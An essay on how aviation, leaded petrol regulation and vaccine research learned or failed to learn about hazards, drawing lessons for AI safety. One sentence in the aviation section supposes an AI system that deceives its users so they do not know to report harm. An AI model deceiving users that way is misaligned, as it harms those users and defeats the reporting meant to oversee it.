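Investigators also need to hear about flights that ended safely, because crashes are now too rare to reveal every hazard. Pilots might not want to admit a mistake to the FAA, which can take away their licence, so the FAA pays for the national reporting system but NASA runs it. NASA's analysts look for urgent hazards first, then combine reports of the same event, remove anything that could identify the reporter and add the reports to a public database. Regulations forbid the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone. By 1996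 NASA had processed more than 338,000 reports without breaching any reporter's confidentiality.

Before a new type of aircraft carries passengers, its manufacturer has to show the regulator that the design meets safety standards, a process called certification. The manufacturer's engineers list the ways each system could fail and rate how bad the result would be. The worse the result, the less likely the failure has to be. FAA guidance sets the limit for a failure that could destroy the aircraft at about one in a billion per hour of flight. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so nobody can test this probability directly. Engineers calculate it instead, using assumptions about how often parts fail and how pilots react.

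Those assumptions can be wrong, and certifiers would keep using them if investigations and near-miss reports didn't expose the errors. Certification lets the regulator require a correction on every aircraft of the same type, rather than leaving each airline to decide whether to act on what investigators found.

Many countries report poorly on their accident investigations. Only 63% of investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023 produced a report that met the international requirements, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. The share was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025.

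### Passenger risk by decade

MIT professor Arnold Barnett measures the risk of flying as a passenger's chance of dying each time they board a flight. He counts deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The table gives his worldwide figures from MIT News' *Study*, and the last column converts them for easier comparison.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Deaths per 10 million boardings |
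|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | 28.6 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 13.3 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 7.7 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 3.7 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 1.3 |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 0.7 |

The risk has fallen by about 7% a year, roughly halving every decade. Barnett suggests that technology, training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB all contributed, but the study does not establish what caused the fall.

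Progress has been uneven. In 2018–22 the risk in the least safe group of countries was 36.5 times that in the safest group. In the United States, the FAA set out in the late 1990s to cut the fatality rate by 80% by 2007. Barnett's slides, which the research group NEXTOR (2019) published, show that the rate fell by 98%, from 1 death in 2.2 million boardings in 1994–96 to 1 in 127.2 million in 2007–15.

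For more recent years, IATA counts accidents per flight, which is a different measure. In 2025 there were 38.7 million flights and eight fatal accidents, in which 394 people on board died. That is about twice the five-year average of 198, but a single large crash can greatly change a year's total. The fatal accident rate still improved over longer periods, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25.

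An Air India crash in June accounted for 241 of the 394 deaths, and another 64 people died on the airliner in the Washington collision. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) excludes the Air India crash because investigators had not yet established its cause.

### The Space Shuttle's 135 flights

Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official inquiry, wrote that managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer, compares both estimates with the shuttle's record. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5. If the managers had been right, the chance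 of losing two or more in that many flights would have been about one in a million.

Yet the flight record gave the managers little reason to doubt their figure. *Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th flight. If the risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights beforehand was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. A run of 24 safe flights was therefore likely under both estimates, even though they differed by a factor of a thousand. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, which is as many as the world's airlines make in three days.

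An organisation with so few flights has to learn from faults that have not yet caused a disaster. NASA had such a fault in the shuttle's boosters, where hot gas had damaged the rubber seals, called O-rings, on earlier flights. Because the seals had held, NASA's managers believed there was a safety margin. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the damage was a warning. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because of the cold. NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers eventually agreed to go ahead.

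NASA redesigned the boosters afterwards. In 2003 it lost *Columbia* to a different fault, when a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged the wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and managers had again grown used to it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was the latest version of an aircraft from the 1960s. Boeing fitted larger engines and had to mount them higher and further forward, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some steep manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like older 737s, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed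 the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. During development Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as originally planned, and not all of the FAA's engineers learned of the change. Boeing rated a false activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would counter it within seconds.

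A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, and had found the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the changes as small, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

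On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew landed safely with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, but their report left out important details. The aircraft flew again the next morning and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recognise the problem and switch off the motor that moved the tail. In December its analysts estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. It crashed and killed 157 people.

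Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days, and the FAA did not let it fly again for 20 months. The new software compares both sensors and, each time they show the nose too high, pushes it down only once. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees who do certification work.

The 737 MAX crashes are strong evidence that fixes do not always arrive in time, even in an industry that is good at making them. After the first crash, the FAA knew which system was at fault, and Boeing was already working on the correction. The interim instructions relied on much the same mistaken assumption about pilots as the original design.

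### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, beside Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path down the river with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet was about to land on Runway 33, and its approach passed over the route. They collided at about 278 feet, so the helicopter was too high. But even at 200 feet, a helicopter over the east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach.

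The helicopter crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear of it. The NTSB concluded that the crew had never positively identified the jet. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) also lists the close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters already on record around the airport.

| Source | Period | Close calls |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 |
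| Reports that controllers had to file | March 2013 – March 2024 | 90 |
| Cockpit alarms telling airline pilots to climb or descend | 2021–24 | 78 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 85 |

These counts overlap, and the radar data don't show whether the pilots could see each other and were passing safely. The important events are also easier to pick out after a crash than beforehand, among more than 900,000 airline flights.

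Controllers had recognised the danger before the collision, though, and nobody acted on their warnings. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway's approach. The NTSB found no record of the proposal or any reply. One member of the group recalled hearing that the route had to stay because of "continuity of government operations or security". The group later proposed marking three danger spots on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's chart office refused because "hotspots" were for traffic on the ground. FAA rules required an annual review of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce a record of one.

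Other organisations had only part of the evidence. The cockpit alarm does not tell pilots to climb or descend when they are below 900 feet on the way down, so it recorded few conflicts close to the runway. Overall, these alarms were less frequent at the airport than nationally (13.9 per 10,000 flights against 21.7). The Army had no near-miss reports from the area, and neither the airline nor the pilots' union had noticed a heightened risk of collision. An automated FAA system flagged 874 encounters in the area over a three-year period that ended a few months after the accident. FAA reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the encounters as a near collision.

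The FAA removed this part of the route from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision and 12 years after the near miss that had prompted controllers to request the change. People had recorded the warning signs early, but those who understood the danger could not change the route. Incident reporting by AI developers could fail in the same way if nobody has both the duty and the power to act on the reports.

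### What made the learning possible

Aviation's greatest advantage is probably the number of similar flights. Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft along the same approaches, so even a rare fault soon shows up, and a problem that one crew reports is likely to matter to many others.

The losses are also bounded. A crash can kill hundreds of people, but it leaves the investigators, the regulator and the rest of the industry in place. The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* describes how the Wright brothers deliberately limited their losses further, first flying gliders like kites from the ground and then staying low over soft sand while they learned to control them. Unlike the early X-ray technicians, they knew what the danger was. A crashed aircraft is hard to overlook, and its flight recorders help investigators work out what happened. Near misses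 are much harder to see, so people have to report them or search the data for them.

Airlines also benefit from one another's safety. In 1997 airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members agreed that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their data. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins proposes a similar body for AI companies, along with a button that lets users report a harmful or false answer to the company and this body at once. The button would help with faults that users can see, but it would do little about a system that successfully deceived its users, because they would not know they had anything to report.

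## Leaded petrol: a known hazard left in use for decades

Unlike an airline crash, leaded petrol harmed people slowly, in small doses, and most of them never knew it. Scientists warned of the danger before it went on sale in the United States in 1923, but the last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021.

### What lead did in engines and in people

A petrol engine gets more work out of its fuel if the piston squeezes the fuel and air harder before the spark lights them. With ordinary petrol in the 1920s, harder squeezing caused "knock", in which the fuel burned at the wrong moment. Knock wasted power and damaged engines (Sutton, *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*). In December 1921 Midgley, a researcher at General Motors (GM), found that tetraethyl lead, a lead compound, prevented knock. A penny's worth was enough for a gallon, according to the historian Kovarik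 in *Ethyl* (2005).

The lead came out of the exhaust as fine dust. People breathed it in, and young children also swallowed it with dirt from streets and floors. The body stores lead, mostly in the bones, so small doses add up. In children it lowers intelligence, shortens attention spans and makes failure at school more likely. In adults it contributes to high blood pressure, kidney disease, heart disease and strokes. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of the research, states that no level of lead is safe.

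### Early warnings and the deaths of 1924

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. One official proposed experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports this exchange from government archives. The objection amounts to a plan for iteration, in which officials let people use the product and see what goes wrong.

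The Surgeon General, head of the Public Health Service, asked the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley replied that they had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust. In 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and a new contract let Ethyl approve the Bureau's findings before publication. That October, workers making tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Of 49 workers, five died and 35 were severely ill. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau announced that a dangerous build-up of lead in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard,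 a leading authority on lead poisoning, objected that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let dust collect.

Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and on 20 May the Surgeon General convened industry, labour and medical experts in Washington. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, gave one of the precise warnings recorded in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). He estimated the dose of lead from measurements of carbon monoxide, which is also in exhaust. Exhaust would carry about 1.4 milligrams of lead per litre of carbon monoxide. New York street air contained about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000, and a man breathed 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air in ten hours. Henderson concluded that the man would inhale about half a milligram of lead a day, when one milligram a day would almost certainly poison him.

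Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year, and wanted proof beforehand that this was not poisonous. Hamilton said that a factory could control its own conditions, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from a month earlier in which Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed.

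The industry's representatives argued that the additive saved oil. Frank Howard of Ethyl called it an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon go 50% further. The representatives also said they had no practical substitute, but Kovarik shows that they knew this was false. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knock, and Standard Oil was already selling a benzene blend.

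The conference asked for an independent study at public expense. A committee of medical scientists examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers who had been exposed to leaded petrol for up to about two years and others who had not. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its sale and use. It also warned that wider use might be more dangerous and that even the small amounts of lead it had found stored in the body might eventually cause chronic disease, and it said the government should keep investigating. Sales resumed that year, but the Public Health Service did not pay for further study.

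### The Kehoe standard

Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised Ethyl, had promised the conference that the company would stop distributing leaded petrol at once if anyone showed that it was an actual danger to the public. Until then, he said, people should judge such a useful material on facts rather than opinions. One doctor there proposed the opposite rule, to withhold leaded petrol until somebody had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous.

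Nobody can prove that a substance has no ill effects at all, so a strict demand for proof of safety would block almost every new product. This is a serious defence of Kehoe's rule, but the rule works badly when harm takes years to appear. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, points out that the committee never said leaded petrol was safe, but newspapers and the industry treated its report as showing that it was. A two-year study would probably have found no obvious illness whether or not the lead was doing slow damage, just as 24 safe shuttle flights were likely at either estimate of the risk. Meanwhile, sales grew, and objectors had to produce evidence of harm when hardly anyone was funding the research.

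The industry paid for most of what research there was. It built Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid all but one dollar of his yearly salary. He was also Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe boasted that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. He taught that lead in the body was natural, that the body got rid of it as fast as it came in, and that it did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) for young children.

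The idea that lead was natural grew out of a problem with his comparison groups. In an early experiment, untreated guinea pigs contained as much lead as the treated ones because dust from stored cans of the additive had reached their pens. He then found lead in men with no known exposure in Columbus, Ohio, a city he had chosen because leaded petrol had supposedly not been sold there. At the conference, a Yale scientist said that leaded petrol had been widely used in the city and must be the source. Aub said that his own group, using modern methods, found no lead in the excreta of normal people. To settle the matter, somebody had to find out how much lead people would carry without industry.

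### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to this question by accident while measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. After learning to keep it out, he saw that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead.

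In 1965 Patterson published a paper estimating that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. He put the natural concentration in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with more than 1 in cities. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, called him "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument. Patterson lost research funding, and oil-industry members of a university board pressed for his dismissal. Later work on polar ice and ocean sediments confirmed that most of the lead was recent.

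His results showed that the lead came from industry, but not how much illness it caused. In the 1970s Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, and his colleagues collected the baby teeth of about 2,500 schoolchildren, because teeth, unlike blood, keep a record of past exposure. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as family income and status.

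### The phase-out

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut three other exhaust pollutants by 90%. They chose the catalytic converter, a device that lead ruins, so new cars needed unleaded petrol from 1975. To protect health, the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wanted a rule to reduce lead in the petrol that older cars used. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, describe how they drafted that rule as junior employees.

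The EPA first relied on an equation linking lead in air to lead in blood. Critics showed that the data behind it left out other sources of lead, so the agency argued instead that children were swallowing lead in dust near roads. The federal health department still opposed the rule, and its secretary wrote that there was "no firm evidence" of harm to the general public. The EPA issued the rule in December 1973, after a court had ordered it to reach a decision. Ethyl sued and won before a three-judge panel. In March 1976 the full appeals court reversed that decision and held that the Act allowed precautions without proof of actual harm, which ended the use of Kehoe's standard for petrol in American law.

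In the United States, the average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and by 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, with exceptions for aircraft, racing cars and some other uses. Poorer countries took much longer. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries were still using it in 2002. Algeria, the last of them, stopped selling it in July 2021.

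The average blood lead of American children under six fell 78%, from 16.5 µg/dL in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. The share of young children above 10 µg/dL fell 98% between 1976–80 and 1999–2002. Less lead in food and paint also helped, but Bridbord and Hanson attribute most of the decline to cutting lead in petrol, because blood lead fell as petrol lead fell, both in the United States and in other countries.

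Estimates of the total harm are much less certain. A UNEP press release says that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion each year. It doesn't give the figures needed to check this estimate, which are how much petrol raised people's blood lead, how much illness each increase caused and how many people were affected. A 1985 EPA study, cited by Type Investigations (2000), found that before the phase-out lead caused up to 5,000 deaths from heart disease each year in the United States. As a rough check, the same rate across the world's population in 2021 would mean about 165,000 deaths a year, a seventh of UNEP's figure. The EPA's number should be lower because it counted only heart disease, but the gap is wide enough to treat the 1.2 million as uncertain.

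### Why it took fifty years

Leaded petrol stayed in use partly because the harm from its exhaust was slow and diffuse. Lead poisoning among factory workers was dramatic, and within about two years the industry had removed the concentrated additive from filling stations and made its plants safer. The same companies did nothing comparable about exhaust. This contrast is good evidence that visible harm gets faster attention, although the factory fixes also had the advantage of letting Ethyl keep selling its product.

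Researchers also had trouble measuring the harm. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, methods for detecting small amounts of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Even then, there were hardly any children with low exposure to use as a comparison. Bridbord and Hanson note that virtually every American child had more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood before the phase-out, so nobody could have identified the effects of such levels until leaded petrol began to disappear. Much of the learning came after the phase-out had begun, and health officials lowered the level of concern for children from 40 µg/dL in the early 1970s to 10 by the early 1990s.

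The industry's control of research probably did more to prolong the delay. The evidence is unusually direct because it includes contracts and private letters. The Ohio health official Emery Hayhurst defended leaded petrol in an unsigned editorial for the country's main public health journal while secretly consulting for Ethyl. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. Lead companies offered him research money, then threatened to sue when he refused it, and the research stopped. But industry control does not fully explain the 1926 decision. A publicly funded committee made it, and some health officials with no known tie to Ethyl also thought the evidence too weak for a ban. The main effect of the industry's money was to keep that decision in place for another forty years.

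Weak federal powers also helped keep leaded petrol in use. The Surgeon General opened the 1925 conference by saying that no federal law would let his agency restrict tetraethyl lead even if it proved harmful. Henderson noted that the government had such powers over food and asked Congress to extend them. Before 1970 no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect people from environmental hazards, and the EPA issued its rule three years after the Clean Air Act passed. That timing is strong evidence that legal powers mattered, though catalytic converters would have removed lead gradually in any case. But cities and states had the power to ban leaded petrol in the 1920s. They used it and later lifted their bans, New York City after more than three years. The power to ban was of little use without independent research to justify keeping the bans.

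### Could anyone have seen the problem?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has used leaded petrol as an example of iteration failing. Before or soon after the first sales in the 1920s, scientists had identified the poison, how it would reach people and why the damage would be easy to miss. That makes it unlikely that iteration failed because nobody could see the problem.

They were wrong about the dose, however. Henderson's figure of half a milligram a day implies at least 100 micrograms of lead in each cubic metre of street air. Bridbord and Hanson report that levels above 2 micrograms were common in American cities around 1970. Busy streets were worse than the average, but Henderson's figure was still probably many times too high. He expected a great increase in ordinary lead poisoning, and Kehoe could truthfully say it had not happened. Nobody at the conference foresaw that far smaller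 amounts would make children do worse at school, and the committee studied only adult workers.

The critics could therefore see that leaded petrol was hazardous, but they could not observe it harming people. The hazard was enough to justify more research, and the committee of 1926 asked for money to do it. Iteration depends on somebody checking what goes wrong, and for forty years most of the people with the money to check were selling lead.

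## Covid-19 vaccines: research done before the need was known

Scientists had finished much of the research needed for Covid-19 vaccines before the virus appeared, whereas officials let leaded petrol go on sale before anyone had paid for the research that could show its harm. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani et al., 2023) traced at least $337 million of US public money for the vaccine research between 1985 and 2019. During the pandemic, the US government spent more than $31 billion, mostly on buying doses.

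### The pieces that existed before 2020

A vaccine shows the immune system part of a virus, so that the body can prepare antibodies before it meets the virus itself. Older vaccines contain weakened or killed virus, or a viral protein made in a factory. Messenger RNA (mRNA) is the molecule that carries instructions from a gene to the parts of a cell that make proteins. An mRNA vaccine contains the instructions for one viral protein, and the recipient's cells make that protein. According to *Nanotechnology-enabled immunoengineering approaches to advance therapeutic applications*, this saved time because growing cells that produce coronavirus protein pure enough for human use is slow. A manufacturer can also switch to a new virus by changing the instructions and keeping most of the process the same.

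The idea of mRNA vaccines had three problems. The first was that human cells treat foreign RNA as a sign of infection. Sensors in the cell detect it and trigger a response that causes inflammation and reduces the amount of protein the cell makes. *Advances in molecular adjuvants for nucleic acid vaccines* recounts how Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed in 2005 that replacing uridine, one of the four building blocks of RNA, with the slightly different pseudouridine weakened this response and increased protein production. Moderna and the partnership of Pfizer and BioNTech both used a later version of this change. The German company CureVac left its mRNA unmodified, and its Covid-19 vaccine was only 48% effective in a large trial. This suggests the modification helps, but CureVac also used a smaller dose and tested its vaccine against newer variants.

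Second, bare mRNA can't easily enter cells, and enzymes in the body quickly destroy it. Lipid nanoparticles, tiny fatty particles, protect it on the way and help release it once a cell has taken them in. *Oral mRNA Vaccines Against Infectious Diseases* reports that researchers had used fatty bubbles to get mRNA into human cells by 1989, and *Vaccines’ New Era-RNA Vaccine* dates the modern particle with four ingredients to 2001. In 2018 regulators approved patisiran, which uses such particles to carry another kind of RNA, for a rare nerve disease. By then companies had also tested mRNA vaccines in people against rabies, influenza and other diseases, but none had reached the market.

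The third problem was the shape of the spike, the protein a coronavirus uses to enter a cell. The spike changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell. The most useful antibodies recognise the spike before this change, but spikes made in a laboratory tend to change too early. In 2017 researchers working on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by another coronavirus, replaced two of the spike's roughly 1,350 amino acids with proline, a stiff amino acid, at the point where the protein refolds. The altered spike produced stronger and broader antibody responses than the natural one, according to *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*.

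*Nanoparticle display of prefusion coronavirus spike elicits S1-focused cross-reactive antibody response* reports that the same two changes work on the spikes of the MERS, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and Covid-19 viruses. Coronavirus spikes refold in much the same way, so vaccine designers could work out where to make the changes in a new spike from the virus's genome alone.

Stabilising the spike was probably helpful rather than essential, although *Oral mRNA Vaccines Against Infectious Diseases* calls it vital to how well mRNA vaccines work. AstraZeneca's vaccine used the natural spike and still prevented about 70% of cases in its first large trials. That vaccine also relied on earlier work, because it delivered the spike gene inside a harmless chimpanzee virus that scientists at Oxford had already tested in people as part of a MERS vaccine.

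### From genome to authorisation

| Date | Event | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese researchers publish the genome | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settle their vaccine's design | 2 |
| 16 March 2020 | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July 2020 | Moderna and Pfizer start their large trials | 198 |
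| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer vaccine | 326 |
| 11 December 2020 | The United States authorises the Pfizer vaccine | 335 |
| 18 December 2020 | The United States authorises Moderna's vaccine | 342 |

In Pfizer's trial of more than 43,000 people, eight people who received the vaccine fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 162 in the equally large placebo group. The vaccine prevented 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). *Profiles of current COVID-19 vaccines* reports that Moderna's vaccine prevented 94.1%.

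Earlier research explains why the design took only two days better than it explains the speed of the trials and manufacturing that followed. The trials produced results quickly because the virus was widespread. With a rare disease, researchers might wait years for 170 participants to fall ill. Governments also ordered doses before they knew the results, so companies could start mass production during the trials. Although the design took two days, the vaccine arrived too late for the people who had died by the end of 2020. Countries had reported about 1.8 million deaths by then, and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the true number was at least 3 million.

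Estimates of how many deaths the vaccines prevented differ widely. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of how the virus spread to the deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines and counted the additional deaths. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the first year based on official death counts, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year). These estimates may be too high, because the researchers assumed that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, when they would probably have been more cautious.

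*Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020–2024* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) estimates that vaccination saved only about 2.5 million lives, over a longer period. It multiplies the number of vaccinated people in each age group by an assumed risk of dying if infected and an assumed level of protection, and the result depends heavily on those two assumptions. Both studies cover all Covid-19 vaccines, including many that don't use mRNA, so neither shows how many lives the mRNA research saved. Even the lower figure is a very large return on the money spent before 2020.

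### Foresight or luck

Researchers had good reasons to study coronaviruses before Covid-19, because two of them had already caused outbreaks. SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 in 2002–04. MERS has caused 2,627 confirmed cases and 947 deaths since 2012, according to *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine*. In 2015 the WHO put both diseases on its first list of priorities for emergency research. Barney Graham, an NIH scientist who helped to stabilise the MERS spike, wanted researchers to study a representative virus from each dangerous family so that the results would apply to related viruses. When Covid-19 appeared, NIH and Moderna were planning to practise a fast response using Nipah, a virus from another family.

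This work had little support, though. By 2016 a team in Texas led by Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi had manufactured a SARS vaccine, but they couldn't raise the money to test it in people because SARS had disappeared. There is still no approved MERS vaccine. Before 2020, coronavirus research had produced no finished vaccine for humans, but it had produced useful parts and trained people, which in the accumulation argument's terms is the capacity to find a solution.

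How far that capacity carries over depends on the virus. Most people recover from Covid-19 and make antibodies against the spike, so scientists had reason to think that a vaccine could work. Cytomegalovirus, by contrast, stays in the body for life, and it can harm babies before birth. Moderna had begun developing an mRNA vaccine against it before the pandemic, and in October 2025 announced that a large trial had failed, with efficacy of between 6% and 23%. The company had more time and experience than it had for its Covid-19 vaccine, and used the same basic technology, but the result was much worse. Influenza falls between the two. Moderna's flu vaccine was 26.6% more effective than a standard one in adults aged 50 and over, according to *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* (Pecci, 2026).

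Choosing to study coronaviruses was therefore mostly foresight, but it was partly luck that the pandemic virus belonged to a family that vaccines work well against.

### Forty years without an HIV vaccine

In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later there is still no licensed vaccine, although governments, charities and companies have spent billions of dollars looking for one.

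The most encouraging HIV vaccine trial took place in Thailand and reported its results in 2009. Among about 16,400 volunteers, 51 people in the vaccine group and 74 in the placebo group became infected, which gave an efficacy of 31%. Researchers adapted the vaccine for southern Africa and tested it on 5,400 people, but stopped in early 2020 after counting 129 infections in the vaccine group and 123 in the placebo group. Two large trials of a different design, by Johnson & Johnson, failed in 2021 and 2023. An earlier vaccine from Merck may have made some men more likely to catch the virus.

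HIV mutates so fast that a single patient carries many versions of it. Sugars hide much of its surface protein from antibodies, and the virus inserts its genes into human cells soon after infection. Almost nobody clears it naturally, so vaccine researchers have no successful immune response to imitate. More money would not have removed these obstacles, though it might have helped researchers find a way around them.

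HIV research still produced many useful results. By 2002, HIV scientists were using a proline to hold the virus's surface protein in shape, and *Proscan* lists this design alongside the coronavirus spike as an example of the same technique. The government originally set up NIH's Vaccine Research Center, where Graham worked, to find an HIV vaccine. Drugs made HIV infection a condition people can live with, and in 2025 the United States approved a twice-yearly injection that prevents almost all infections.

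Decades of research on an HIV vaccine produced knowledge, some of which helped with Covid-19, but there is still no effective HIV vaccine. The case for accumulating safety research therefore shouldn't treat the amount of research as a measure of readiness. Alignment researchers might similarly learn a great deal from current models and still lack a method that works on transformative AI.

### The 2019 ranking of prepared countries

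Preparing for a pandemic takes more than vaccine research. In October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of Covid-19, two American research organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which used 140 questions to score 195 countries from 0 to 100. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* lists the six areas the questions covered: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, the health system, compliance with international norms, and general vulnerability to biological threats.

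The average score was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5, followed by Britain with 77.9 and the Netherlands with 75.6. New Zealand, which later kept the virus out for most of 2020 and 2021, ranked 35th.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020), one of the first comparisons, found no correlation between a country's score and either its Covid-19 deaths or how quickly it detected the virus. Several other studies found that countries with higher scores had more deaths.

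However, reported deaths are a poor basis for such a comparison. A country with good laboratories and death records counts more of its Covid-19 deaths, so being well prepared can make its figures look worse. Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both effects and held national income constant. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that countries scoring 10% higher on the Index had fewer deaths.

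| Deaths in the 300 days after a country's first case | Ratio for each extra 10% on the Index | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Corrected for missing data | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Corrected for missing data and age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

After both corrections, a 10% higher score on the Index was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, though the interval only just excludes a ratio above 1. The association was stronger after 100 days, with a ratio of 0.84.

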